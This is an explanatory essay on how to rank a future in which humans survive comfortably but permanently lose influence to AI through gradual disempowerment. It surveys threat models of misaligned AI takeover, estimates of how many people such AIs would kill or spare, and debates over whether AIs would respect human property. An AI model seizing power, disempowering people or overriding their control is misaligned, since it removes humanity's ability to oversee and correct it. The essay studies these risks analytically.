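# Comfortable but powerless human survival under gradual disempowerment: how to rank it, and what it implies for the pace of AI

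## What the outcome is, and how to describe it before ranking it

Comfortable powerlessness is a possible outcome of the development of artificial intelligence (AI). People survive, with long lives and a high standard of living, but permanently lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, which AI systems or institutions run by AI decide instead. The two outcomes to compare it with are extinction, in which no people remain, and flourishing, in which people survive, live well and keep a real share, individually or collectively, in deciding the long-run future. How comfortable powerlessness ranks against these matters for choices people face now, such as how fast to develop more capable AI. Someone who thinks it nearly as good as flourishing can accept risks that someone who thinks it nearly as bad as extinction would reject.

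A self-interested evaluator ranks futures only by how their own life goes in them. An impartial evaluator counts everyone's good equally, including that of possible future people and any other beings with interests. Both will usually rank flourishing first and extinction last, but they may disagree sharply about how comfortable powerlessness compares with either. For the self-interested evaluator, it can come a close second to flourishing, because a long, healthy and well-supplied life contains most of what flourishing would have brought them. The impartial evaluator has to consider a future that may hold far more lives than have existed so far, in which the comfort of the people alive at the start is a small part of the total value. Comfortable powerlessness is then almost as great a loss as extinction if the AIs make nothing of value out of the rest of that future, but the loss may be slight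 if they fill it with good lives.

A third standpoint is the person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, nobody is worse off for never having been born, so the harm of extinction lies mainly in what happens to people already alive. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, contrasts this view with totalism, which measures the goodness of a future by adding up the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. Totalism leads quite naturally to the conclusion that early extinction would be enormously bad, but it is much less clear what a person-affecting view implies about extinction.

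### How gradual disempowerment works

If AI systems suddenly seized power and then treated people kindly, people would be comfortable but powerless. Gradual disempowerment, a slower process, might lead to the same outcome. In this process, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without any sudden seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) states the idea most fully, and by October 2026 it had reached general news audiences through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

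The argument starts from two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today. The first is that people steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The second is that they run on human labour and thought, which gives whoever is in charge a motive to keep people fed, educated and reasonably willing. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP, and labour has taken around 60 per cent of GDP for more than a century, so most of the economy consists of people making things for other people. States need citizens for taxes, military service and everyday compliance with the law, and even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse an order. Culture has a cruder safeguard, because beliefs that badly damaged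 their communities tended to disappear when those communities failed.

AI could remove the need for human workers. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work better and more cheaply, people can't make that move again. Firms that don't insist on close human oversight then outcompete those that do. Developers can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. People who expect a skill to be automated also stop investing in it, which makes its automation more likely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, adds an earlier stage, in which workers compete with teams of people and AI rather than with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, even though their output reflects human values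 less well than unaided human work does, important work will begin to reflect human values less well while people are still nominally doing it.

People lose influence over the economy, the state and culture. Wages disappear, and unless someone redistributes income, so does the consumer spending that directs production. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to develop its citizens' abilities or respond to their wishes. Automated police and soldiers cannot refuse orders for reasons of conscience, and surveillance may allow a government to stop an uprising before it starts. AI systems come to produce and select much of what people read and watch, and to act as their advisers, therapists and romantic partners.

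For the political step of their argument, Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income instead of taxing their citizens, and are less responsive to them as a result. This is the nearest thing to a test case, but it supports only part of the argument. The rulers of Saudi Arabia and Oman have shared enough oil income to give most citizens a decent standard of living, while allowing them little say in government. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, is therefore wrong to group the two with Venezuela as rentier states where most citizens live in abject poverty. The comparison supports the claim that a state which does not need its people's taxes can ignore their opinions, but it does not settle whether such a state lets them go hungry. All of these states also still need human officials and soldiers, which a fully automated state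 would not.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between systems can run in any direction, so a healthy system may not correct a failing one. Voters might use the state to protect their incomes, but companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and win rules that let them replace more workers. A remedy can also create a weakness elsewhere. If the state supports everyone out of AI revenue, people have an income but become dependent on the state when it no longer depends on them.

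No AI system has to disobey anyone for this to happen. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, said in an interview with Wiblin recorded in August 2025 that competition could push civilisation towards a future that people no longer control, even if AIs faithfully follow their operators' goals.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to AI is not bad in itself. It argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that AI that shared their goals might increase their effective control over events. It also asks why people could not deal with the problems as they emerge. One reply is that losses of human influence reinforce each other, so people's means of dealing with the problems weaken too, though that depends on how quickly and visibly this happens. *Why do we need social singularity?*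 (2026) points out that the argument for gradual disempowerment also assumes uninterrupted technical progress in AI. The argument rests on incentives and historical comparison, and its proponents list measuring human influence among the work still to do.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people are rich but have a shrinking share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. The contrast looks somewhat different in each system:

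| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well on capital income or redistribution, while AI makes a growing share of economic decisions | AI activity outbids people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable |
| Culture | Human art and traditions thrive but become marginal, as with many Indigenous cultures in North America today | People can no longer understand the dominant culture, or it manipulates them for ends that are not theirs |
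| State | Crime is low, services are good and elections continue, but votes have little effect on policy | The state treats people as a nuisance to manage, under laws they cannot comprehend |

Comfortable powerlessness is the complete and permanent form of the left-hand condition. Whether a society could remain in that condition or would slide into absolute disempowerment is a separate question.

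### Existential catastrophe in which nobody dies

Kulveit and colleagues call permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe, a term that can apply even if humanity survives. Greaves finds two faults in the simplest definition of the term, the extinction of the human species. Humanity must die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, so only a premature end can be a catastrophe. The species itself is also not what matters, since descendants who had evolved into a different species might carry on everything worth having. Correcting both faults gives the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life originating on Earth. People who study the subject still find this too narrow, because it leaves out futures that look about as bad although life continues. For example, a totalitarian regime could use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and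 keep most future people in very poor conditions.

The usual definitions therefore refer to lost potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as an event that either ends Earth-originating intelligent life too early or drastically and permanently destroys its chance of developing in a desirable way. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts catastrophes by what humanity is permanently left with: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives but has little or no value. The inhabitants of such a dystopia need not die early or even dislike it, since the loss may be what the future could otherwise have contained.

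"Potential" is a vague word, and Greaves concludes that, properly understood, it comes down to expected value, the average of how good the possible futures are, weighted by their probabilities. In simplified form, an event is then an existential catastrophe if

V(before) − V(after) > α × [V(before) − V(extinction)]

Here V(before) and V(after) are the expected values of the future before and after the event, V(extinction) is the future's value if humanity painlessly died out at once, and α is some large fraction. For illustration, if V(extinction) is 0, V(before) is 100 and α is 0.8, then comfortable powerlessness is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is worth less than 20.

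Under a definition based on value, we have to rank comfortable powerlessness before we can call it an existential catastrophe, so that label can't be a reason for ranking it low. Greaves also points out that AI replacing humans need not be a catastrophe from the impartial standpoint, provided the successors are intelligent and sentient, or create many other beings with good lives.

A more descriptive approach avoids this circularity. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. They describe the state of the world by its levels of biological survival, civilisational capacity and meaningful human agency. Comfortable powerlessness scores high on the first two and close to zero on the third. They say that whether so low a score makes the outcome existential is partly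 a normative judgement about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. They also warn that estimating risk by adding up only the scenarios that pass through a civilisation-scale disaster will miss disempowerment that arrives without one.

Vladimir Nesov's *Levels of Doom* makes similar distinctions for everyday argument, with eutopia (a future that is good for humanity) at the top, disempowerment in the middle and extinction at the bottom. Disempowerment causes confusion because some people take it to imply extinction, while others see it as a perfectly good outcome. Many people today feel powerless but fine, so comfortable powerlessness seems to them like more of the same. Nesov complains that warnings about extinction therefore don't persuade people who expect humanity to survive without power, even when the reasons behind the warnings apply equally to losing power. Pleas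 for eutopia also fail to persuade those who think disempowerment would be about as good and much easier to get.

### Five questions to settle first

Anyone about to rank such a future can avoid most of this confusion by first answering five questions about it:

1. How rich are people in absolute terms?
2. Which decisions can they still change?
3. Is the loss permanent?
4. May people enhance themselves and rise to the level of the ruling AIs?
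5. What do the AIs do with everything else?

The order runs roughly from what an inhabitant would notice every day to what an inhabitant might never notice at all.

Wealth comes first because the share of income going to people is a poor guide to how they live. If people received 1 per cent of income, they would together have ten times today's entire world output if the economy had grown a thousandfold, but only a tenth of today's output if it had grown tenfold, and in that case most would be destitute. What the wealth will buy also matters. Kulveit and colleagues describe economies in which entertainment and mood-altering drugs are plentiful while land and energy are unaffordable, so a good description has to mention housing, food and medical care as well as income.

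Knowing whether elections take place isn't enough to answer the question about decisions. Politicians might keep their offices but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Under a more useful test from Sienicki and Sienicki, people have meaningful agency if they can in practice, through suitable institutions, shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern what AI does. Nobody has to supervise every action or understand every machine. On this test, a society can delegate nearly all its daily business to AI and still hold power, as long as it could take the business back or change the terms. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise holds that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling the AI systems.

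It helps to say which kind of power people have lost. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* summarises three forms of disempowerment from Bales (2024), *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get desirable things. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Comfortable powerlessness is disenfranchisement with little or no incapacitation, with or without domination. People who can choose a home, a partner and a religion but have no say over what becomes of the solar system live under a different regime from people whose AI guardians make those personal choices too, even if both groups are equally well fed.

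Anyone describing the outcome should also specify whose influence they mean. Hardly anyone alive today can change the course of civilisation alone, so the power people would lose is mostly collective. If a few hundred people commanded all the AIs, humanity would in some sense still be in charge, but nearly everyone would be powerless.

Sienicki and Sienicki set a demanding standard for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation and even a long interruption of control do not meet this standard. They also distinguish how much influence people have at a given time from the probability that they will avoid losing it for good. A society with very little influence now can have a better chance of avoiding permanent loss than one with a good deal of influence.

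Nobody living in such a future could be certain whether the loss of power was permanent. Greaves gives the example of a global dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. It would be strange to say that this small chance kept the takeover from being a catastrophe. So it is better to give a probability of recovery than to call the loss permanent or temporary. The description should also include what recovery would take, since a right to vote the AIs out is better than a hope that they might relent.

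The definition of comfortable powerlessness answers the first three questions, at least roughly, but leaves the last two open. Futures that differ on those two can deserve very different ranks.

Nesov treats enhancement as the crux. For Nesov, a future that is good for humanity gives biological humans the resources and freedom to become transhuman, with no hard ceiling on how much they can matter in the long run. Transhumans have abilities far beyond the ordinary human range, for instance because they run their minds on computers, think faster and keep backup copies. The change must be voluntary and self-directed, and it may be as hard to achieve as world-class success is today. A future fails the test if the AIs forbid such growth, or allow it but give those who grow only ornamental roles. It also fails if people die unwillingly of old age or disease.

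The test matters because it allows for outcomes in which people start out powerless but can gain power later. In a discussion of the Kulveit paper, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one commenter found it hard to imagine a world after advanced AI where unenhanced humans were anything more than housecats, living among far more powerful creatures and mostly cared for. The commenter preferred a version in which some people rose to various higher levels, with stricter duties of care towards those below the higher they went. This would change little for someone who remained an ordinary human, but it would change the position of humanity as a whole, since some of the beings in charge would once have been people. If enough of them had a real say, the outcome would fit the definition of flourishing better than that of comfortable powerlessness.

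The last question concerns all the resources that people do not use. These include most of the economy and, over a long enough time, the cosmic endowment (all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually reach). Kulveit and colleagues picture an economy devoted almost entirely to building computing infrastructure and running calculations that people cannot understand, for goals that have nothing to do with people. Greaves allows that the successors may instead lead good lives or create beings who do. A self-interested evaluator can nearly ignore the answer so long as the AIs leave people enough land and energy, but for an impartial evaluator it may outweigh the other four answers combined. An impartial evaluator also has to judge what the AIs' own lives are worth.

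### What happens when the answers are missing

Public estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, are hard to compare because people define doom differently. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports figures from 10–20 per cent for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to 99.99 per cent for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. It also reports that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Duvenaud told Wilbin that the probability of doom by 2100 was 70–80 per cent, defining doom as the destruction of much of what humanity values. Someone could consistently accept both his estimate and Hinton's if Hinton's referred only to human extinction.

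A 2024 exchange on an online forum illustrates the problem. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Leong (2024) presented a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung, in which Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 and gives extinction as one example of disempowerment. The argument has four premises: AI capable of disempowering humanity is practically possible by then, competition will lead someone to build it, some of it will have goals its designers did not intend, and such AI will try to disempower humanity because doing so is useful for a wide range of goals.

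One reader objected that "disempowerment" covered two very different futures. In one, people receive less than 1 per cent of world income but have a high absolute standard of living and are generally treated well. In the other, they live in perpetual poverty and oppression. The reader thought the first was acceptable and more or less the default result of AI, and the second much worse and less likely. An argument that established only "disempowerment" might therefore sound like proof of a disaster, even if it proved no more than the outcome this reader already expected and did not mind.

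Dung conceded that the notion could have been clearer and said it was closer to the second future, mainly perpetual oppression or extinction. Dung added that the ambiguity mattered only for the fourth premise, about what powerful AI would try to do. Someone who expects AIs to compromise with people instead of destroying them will find the rich version far more probable than the oppressed one. Once the term was clear, the two still disagreed on a factual question, whether AIs with their own goals would bargain with people or crush them. They went on to argue about it in the thread using economists' theories of war.

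Even the reader's improved wording answers only the question about wealth and partly addresses the one about power. "Generally good treatment" could describe a working democracy that owns little, or a population that is well cared for but has no say in how it lives. The wording also leaves open whether people could regain a larger share or join those who hold the rest. Because it omits what happens to the other 99 per cent of world income, a self-interested evaluator could form a provisional view of this future, but an impartial one would have almost no basis for doing so.

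## Judging whether powerless people would stay alive and comfortable

For the people living through it, comfortable powerlessness is far better than extinction only if the comfort lasts. People without power cannot defend their living standards, so they depend on what AI systems and the institutions that run on them continue to provide. A forecast has to cover both the transition, when many people might die, and the chance in each later year that the survivors lose what they have.

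### Why keeping people alive would cost so little

Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that if AI development stays on its present course, people will probably end up alive and well supplied but permanently without power. The argument starts from how people treat animals. Species tend to die out under human pressure when they are expensive to preserve, and farm animals suffer because farmers profit from methods that hurt them. Superintelligent AIs (AIs far more capable than any person) would have no use for people, so they would have no reason to exploit them. Their technology would also make excellent housing and medicine almost free. Only matter and energy would stay scarce, so people could live very well on a tiny share of both, though they would never get a larger one.

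In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how much AIs would give up by keeping people alive. AIs that expanded their industry as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the planet apart for materials, and to spare people they would have to pause while they moved everyone into shelters. Greenblatt thinks this pause would probably last less than a month and very likely less than a year. Some galaxies drift out of reach during any delay because the universe is expanding, but he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of everything the AIs could eventually use. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might bring the loss closer to a trillionth. Leaving the Earth habitable and building in space instead would probably delay the AIs by less than a year, and he estimates that loss at around a billionth.

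The ways of preserving humanity that take the fewest resources are not comfortable. AIs with only a very slight motive to preserve humanity might keep people alive in shelters while destroying the rest of the biosphere. Greenblatt thinks the AIs could give the survivors a whole star a few decades later using a negligible share of their resources, so the poor conditions need not last. Nesov allows for a harsher outcome, in which a superintelligence unwilling to use many resources on humanity lets everybody die and recreates humanity later from genetic data and cultural records. This would kill everyone now alive but preserve what Nesov calls the future of humanity. An impartial evaluator might count that as survival, but a self-interested evaluator can't.

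None of this helps unless the AIs care about people at least a little. Nesov expects that they might, because language models learn from human writing and because even weak attempts to teach them human values could have some lasting effect. Similarly, most people would not want a civilisation of intelligent octopuses to die out if saving it were safe and took few resources. AIs that could keep their values from drifting would then go on caring indefinitely. Greenblatt adds the prospect of reward as a second motive. Aliens whom the AIs met later might reward them for having spared humanity, or the AIs might cooperate with distant agents they could never contact, purely by reasoning about what each side would do (acausal trade). He gives this motive more weight than kindness, although it is much more speculative.

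A commenter under Nesov's post answered with an analogy from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. AIs enclosing the Sun in solar collectors could leave a gap to light the Earth, giving up as small a share of their resources as a billionaire giving away a few dollars, yet billionaires don't give a few dollars to everyone who could use them. Nesov replied that a billionaire faces far more deserving cases than any fortune could cover, while humanity is a single conspicuous case that AIs would have the resources to help. Another commenter thought the outcome fragile, since AIs that valued people slightly less would let them die out and AIs that valued them slightly more would share power. But the gap between a billionth of all resources and, say, a hundredth is a factor of ten million, which leaves plenty of room for comfort without power, even if nobody knows how likely AIs are to give people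 a share in that range.

### Whether slight care means a slight share of resources

Greenblatt measures an AI's care for people by the share of its resources it would spend on them. By his definition, an AI cares slightly if it would spend somewhere between a trillionth and a billionth, however rich it became. Much of the debate in the comments on his post is about whether an AI's care would take this form.

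One commenter objected that a billionth of the reachable universe is still an enormous amount. Nesov puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion, so a billionth is about four galaxies, and ours alone contains a hundred billion stars. An AI that simply compared its options would preserve Earth only if it valued that more than four galaxies of whatever it liked best. The commenter gave the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit money on apples.

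The two sides are describing different rules for spending:

- **Budget rule:** the AI sets aside a share *s* of its resources for people, and spares them if *s* is larger than the share that sparing them costs, about 10⁻⁹.
- **Comparison rule:** the AI spares people only if it values them more than the best other use of the same resources.

Under the budget rule, an AI with more resources can more easily spare what people need. Having more resources makes no difference under the comparison rule, because keeping people still means giving up the same number of galaxies.

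Greenblatt replied that people often follow something like the budget rule. Few would kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy, or kill aliens for their belongings when leaving them alone meant giving up very little. He thinks AIs are reasonably likely to pick up a small preference like this, even if developers work on alignment only as much as is commercially useful. His critics answered that this generalises from one example, the human mind, which developed under very different conditions. They also argued that a system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) would more naturally compare options.

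Another commenter calculated that a kilogram of matter might in principle perform 10³⁵ operations a second. Keeping one person alive for a second, with a hundred times their body weight in equipment, would then use matter that could have performed about 10³⁹ operations, which would take all of today's computers some 3 billion years. This figure only restates the resources needed in computing terms, so it wouldn't change what an AI that follows the budget rule would do. The greater worry is that an AI might use its budget for something other than keeping people alive. It might care slightly about filling the Earth with intelligent life or about maximising law-abiding behaviour, and pursue either in a way that kills everyone.

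Greenblatt also lists cases in which slight care fails to protect people even under the budget rule. The AI may be impatient enough that a month's delay matters a great deal to it. Several AIs may be racing each other and unable to coordinate. Or the AI may never get round to helping, just as human organisations rarely do a good job on tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work. Since nobody has observed how a superintelligent AI spends its resources, his probabilities are judgements about which rule training will produce.

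### Forecasts that separate death from lost influence

Greenblatt's estimate applies to a misaligned takeover, in which AIs that act against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. He counts people as dead if the AIs alter them so drastically, without their informed consent, that the people would consider it about as bad as dying. Extinction means the takeover causes the death of every human within 300 years.

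He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive is not enough. That leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that the motive exists and works (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). He improves these odds slightly because some AIs might care a good deal more, or might not want to expand quickly. He then considers two other ways in which people could die:

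| Cause of death | Chance that it causes extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| AIs that actively want to kill people, or to do something equally bad to them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

Together these give about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the average death toll is around half of humanity (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51).

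Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. In the comments he became less optimistic, raising the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to about 35 per cent, and the chance of something effectively like extinction to about 25 per cent. If the second figure also refers to expansion alone, as it seems to, the same sum gives a total chance of extinction of about a third. He also gave separate figures for the two motives: a 35 per cent chance that AIs care enough for people's own sake, and a 75 per cent chance that trade would give them enough reason. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 per cent, close to his original 85. But he agreed that they are correlated, and the trade figure holds only if AIs take such trade seriously and nobody offers them more for a different outcome, so the true figure on his own assumptions should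 be lower.

These estimates do not transfer directly to gradual disempowerment. Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes power that AIs acquire by trading with people and mostly keeping their agreements, which is how much of a gradual process would work. Without a coup, the deaths in the bottom row of the table largely disappear, and people may keep legal claims to income and property. But competition drives the gradual process, and an uncoordinated race is one case where slight care fails, because any firm or AI that spent resources protecting people would fall behind. The estimates also cover only death, so a survivor in a bare shelter counts the same as one in a villa.

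In the discussion of the *Baseline* post, Nesov suggested probabilities of about 20 per cent for extinction, 2 per cent for humanity getting a significant part of the cosmic endowment, and perhaps 1 per cent for futures that AIs warp against people's wishes. That leaves roughly 77 per cent for permanent disempowerment. Nesov's figures, unlike Greenblatt's, are not conditional on a takeover, so the two extinction estimates are not as close as they look. The 77 per cent may also include futures in which the AIs recreate humanity after everyone now alive has died.

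Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, published an older set of estimates in 2023, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11 per cent, so he expected mass death in about half of takeovers. He added 9 per cent for mass death from other causes, such as a more destructive war, and 15 per cent for ruining the future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia. In total, he gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and most people survive in more than half of that (26 points). The figures predate most of the progress that has made the subject urgent and are now mainly of historical interest.

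Surveys of many experts would be a better guide than three individuals, but the best-known ones don't ask about comfortable powerlessness separately. The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer in 2023 was 5 per cent on most versions of the question and 10 per cent on one. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing for encouraging alarm. The word "similarly" also makes each answer depend on how the respondent ranks comfortable powerlessness. Respondents will include it only if they think it is nearly as bad as extinction, so two people who expect exactly the same future could answer 5 per cent and 60 per cent. Nobody can recover the separate probabilities of extinction and comfortable powerlessness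 from the total.

More recent forecasts measure other things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts and 70 per cent among superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). Such an event could precede any of the futures compared here, and people could lose all their influence without one. A more useful survey would have respondents estimate the chance that nearly everyone dies, the chance that people survive but permanently lose influence, and how well off the survivors would be in that case.

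### What people would live on

In a gradual process, people would depend on income and law before they depended on the mercy of a superintelligence. Several years of good wages would not show that people could support themselves afterwards. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the early tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

Owning capital is the obvious substitute. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) expects the value of stocks, patents and real estate to grow about as fast as the economy, which might double every month once robots do nearly all the work. Even a small holding would soon make its owner rich. But many people own none of these assets, and Hanson warns that those without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a possible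 future in which early owners of AI shares stay rich forever and people who began without capital stay poor.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that people would not stay in charge even if they owned everything at the start. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the government, but within one or two centuries they had lost their dominance. Wealth moved into factories and railways, which earned far more than farmland. Aristocrats could not simply buy a share of the whole economy, because most of the growth came from new firms. Today's index funds have the same limitation, since they mainly track established companies. Some of the gains also go to the people who run the new businesses, because they understand those businesses better than investors do.

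Readers of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disputed the example of the aristocracy. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the survivors and leaves out the French royal family and the Qing dynasty. In the eighteenth century, nobles made up perhaps 3 to 4 million of Europe's 170 to 190 million people, about 2 per cent, and far fewer people now live off inherited land. This history is good evidence that owners of old capital can lose power, but much weaker evidence about comfort, because aristocrats who lost their estates could still find jobs, unlike people made obsolete by AI. Another reader argued that reliable alignment would change the comparison, because aristocrats would probably have kept their position if a share of industrialists and workers equal to their share of capital had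 been wholly devoted to enriching them.

People without capital would need transfers. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare the main proposals by how much control each gives the recipients. A basic income gives them cash but no control beyond their votes in elections. A sovereign wealth fund lets the state act as a shareholder for them, and direct grants of shares let them vote at company meetings. The proposal that gives them the most control is for each citizen to own some machinery and a switch to shut it down, so that people could withdraw capital as strikers withdraw their labour. Trammell and Ho do not think the weaker schemes must fail, because nearly every developed country already supports large groups whose labour it values little, especially the elderly, and they see nothing that would make it impossible to continue.

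That precedent is encouraging but incomplete, because pensioners vote and have working children, and the workers who pay for them expect to be old one day. The proposals also have a problem specific to this outcome. A scheme becomes more secure as it gives people more control over production, but people who could collectively shut down the economy would not be powerless. Those who had lost their influence would have to rely on the weaker kinds of support.

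### Whether AIs would respect human property

Property might protect people even if they had no influence over anything else. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* begins with the worry that powerful AIs might have reason to take someone's property whenever its value, minus the cost of taking it, exceeded whatever the owner could produce with it. For owners who produce nothing, that would be true of almost everything they had.

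The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that law would still protect people. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a blog post from 2009, he likens living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees do not need the locals to share their values or want their labour, only to respect their property. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people, they have a reason to uphold it. Hanson later applied the comparison to brain emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains, writing that "we rarely kill our retirees and take their stuff". Emulations would remember being human and would expect to retire, so the comparison is weaker for AIs that share neither trait. In *Retiring Humans* he denies that empathy is the only thing protecting the old. A commenter replied that robots would find it easier to gang up on humans,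 because the line between the two groups is clear.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi recommends that AIs own property too, which would give them a reason not to seize what humans own. He illustrates this with Alaska in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. The other 49 states have the votes to amend the constitution and seize perhaps a trillion dollars of Alaskan property. He argues that they refrain largely because each would wonder whether it was next. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could seize property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi answered that AIs would keep improving, so each generation would expect to become obsolete and would not want a rule that lets others take the savings of the obsolete.

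*AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, recommends similar rights on different grounds. In its model, humans and AIs under present law face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other side does. If AIs could own property and make contracts, the two sides could build up a habit of small trades that benefit both. Assadi notes that this approach relies on AIs wanting to hire people, whereas his own proposal works even if people live entirely on their investments.

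Filan also argued that each AI might have only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, but that one seizure would give the others less reason to hold back. If the chances were independent, the probability of at least one seizure would be 39 per cent among 100 AIs and over 99 per cent among 1,000. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another. He put the risk of extinction, human slavery or something similar at 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps double that if they do not. His main worry was a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, that quickly outgrew the rest of the economy and no longer needed anyone's trust. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, so he has a commercial interest in AI development continuing.

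Assadi's historical examples are less reassuring than he suggests. The Cherokees took up modern farming and a government on the American model, and the United States took their land anyway. Assadi calls this irrational, because it taught other Native American nations not to trust the United States, but a forecast has to allow for irrational rulers. Even the policy he considers rational, President Jefferson's, aimed to press Native Americans into selling about 90 per cent of their land, on the grounds that modern farmers would need only the remaining tenth. AIs that could use land more productively than people might reason the same way.

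### How comfort could turn into want

Relative disempowerment is most likely to lead to absolute disempowerment through land. Economic growth can make people with a small share of income very rich in manufactured goods, but it cannot create more land on Earth. If AIs wanted land as much as people did, buyers with 1 per cent of the income would end up with about 1 per cent of the land. The same applies to energy and raw materials while their supply cannot keep up with demand. People who already own land would not have to outbid anyone, but they would still need to be able to afford the taxes, and courts would have to keep recognising their title.

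Kulveit and colleagues suggest that shortages could also arise as people's share of spending shrinks, because suppliers may stop making resource-intensive goods that only humans need. Prices would rise first, more for some goods than others, and eventually some necessities might be unavailable at any price. Such shortages are not inevitable, since markets today do serve small groups of rich customers, but they become more likely if supplying people requires separate infrastructure that no AI uses.

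The state is supposed to prevent all this, but it would have less reason to once it no longer needed its citizens. Kulveit, Duvenaud and their co-authors point out that the government could then roll back political rights with little harm to itself. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* adds that democracies redistribute wealth partly because national power has depended on a strong economy. Rivalry between states might therefore stop protecting citizens once the economy no longer depended on their work.

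Property law cannot protect people independently of the state, because legislatures and courts can change it, whether people or AI systems run them. A reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* thought that powerful AIs would abolish the present system or rebuild it without human property rights. The reader added that many humans would also want to change it because ownership would be so unequal.

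### How a small yearly risk adds up

Suppose that people have come through the transition in comfort, and that each year there is a chance *p* of permanently losing it, whether through poverty, oppression or death. The chance that the comfort lasts *t* years is

(1 − *p*)^*t*

Risks that look negligible in any one year become serious over the lifetime of a civilisation:

| Yearly chance of loss | Chance of loss within 100 years | Chance of loss within 1,000 years |
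|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.99% |

The yearly risk must be below about 1 in 950 for a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, and below about 1 in 9,500 for the same chance of lasting a thousand years. Someone who expects an ordinary lifespan can tolerate ten times as much yearly risk as someone who hopes AI medicine will let them live for a thousand years.

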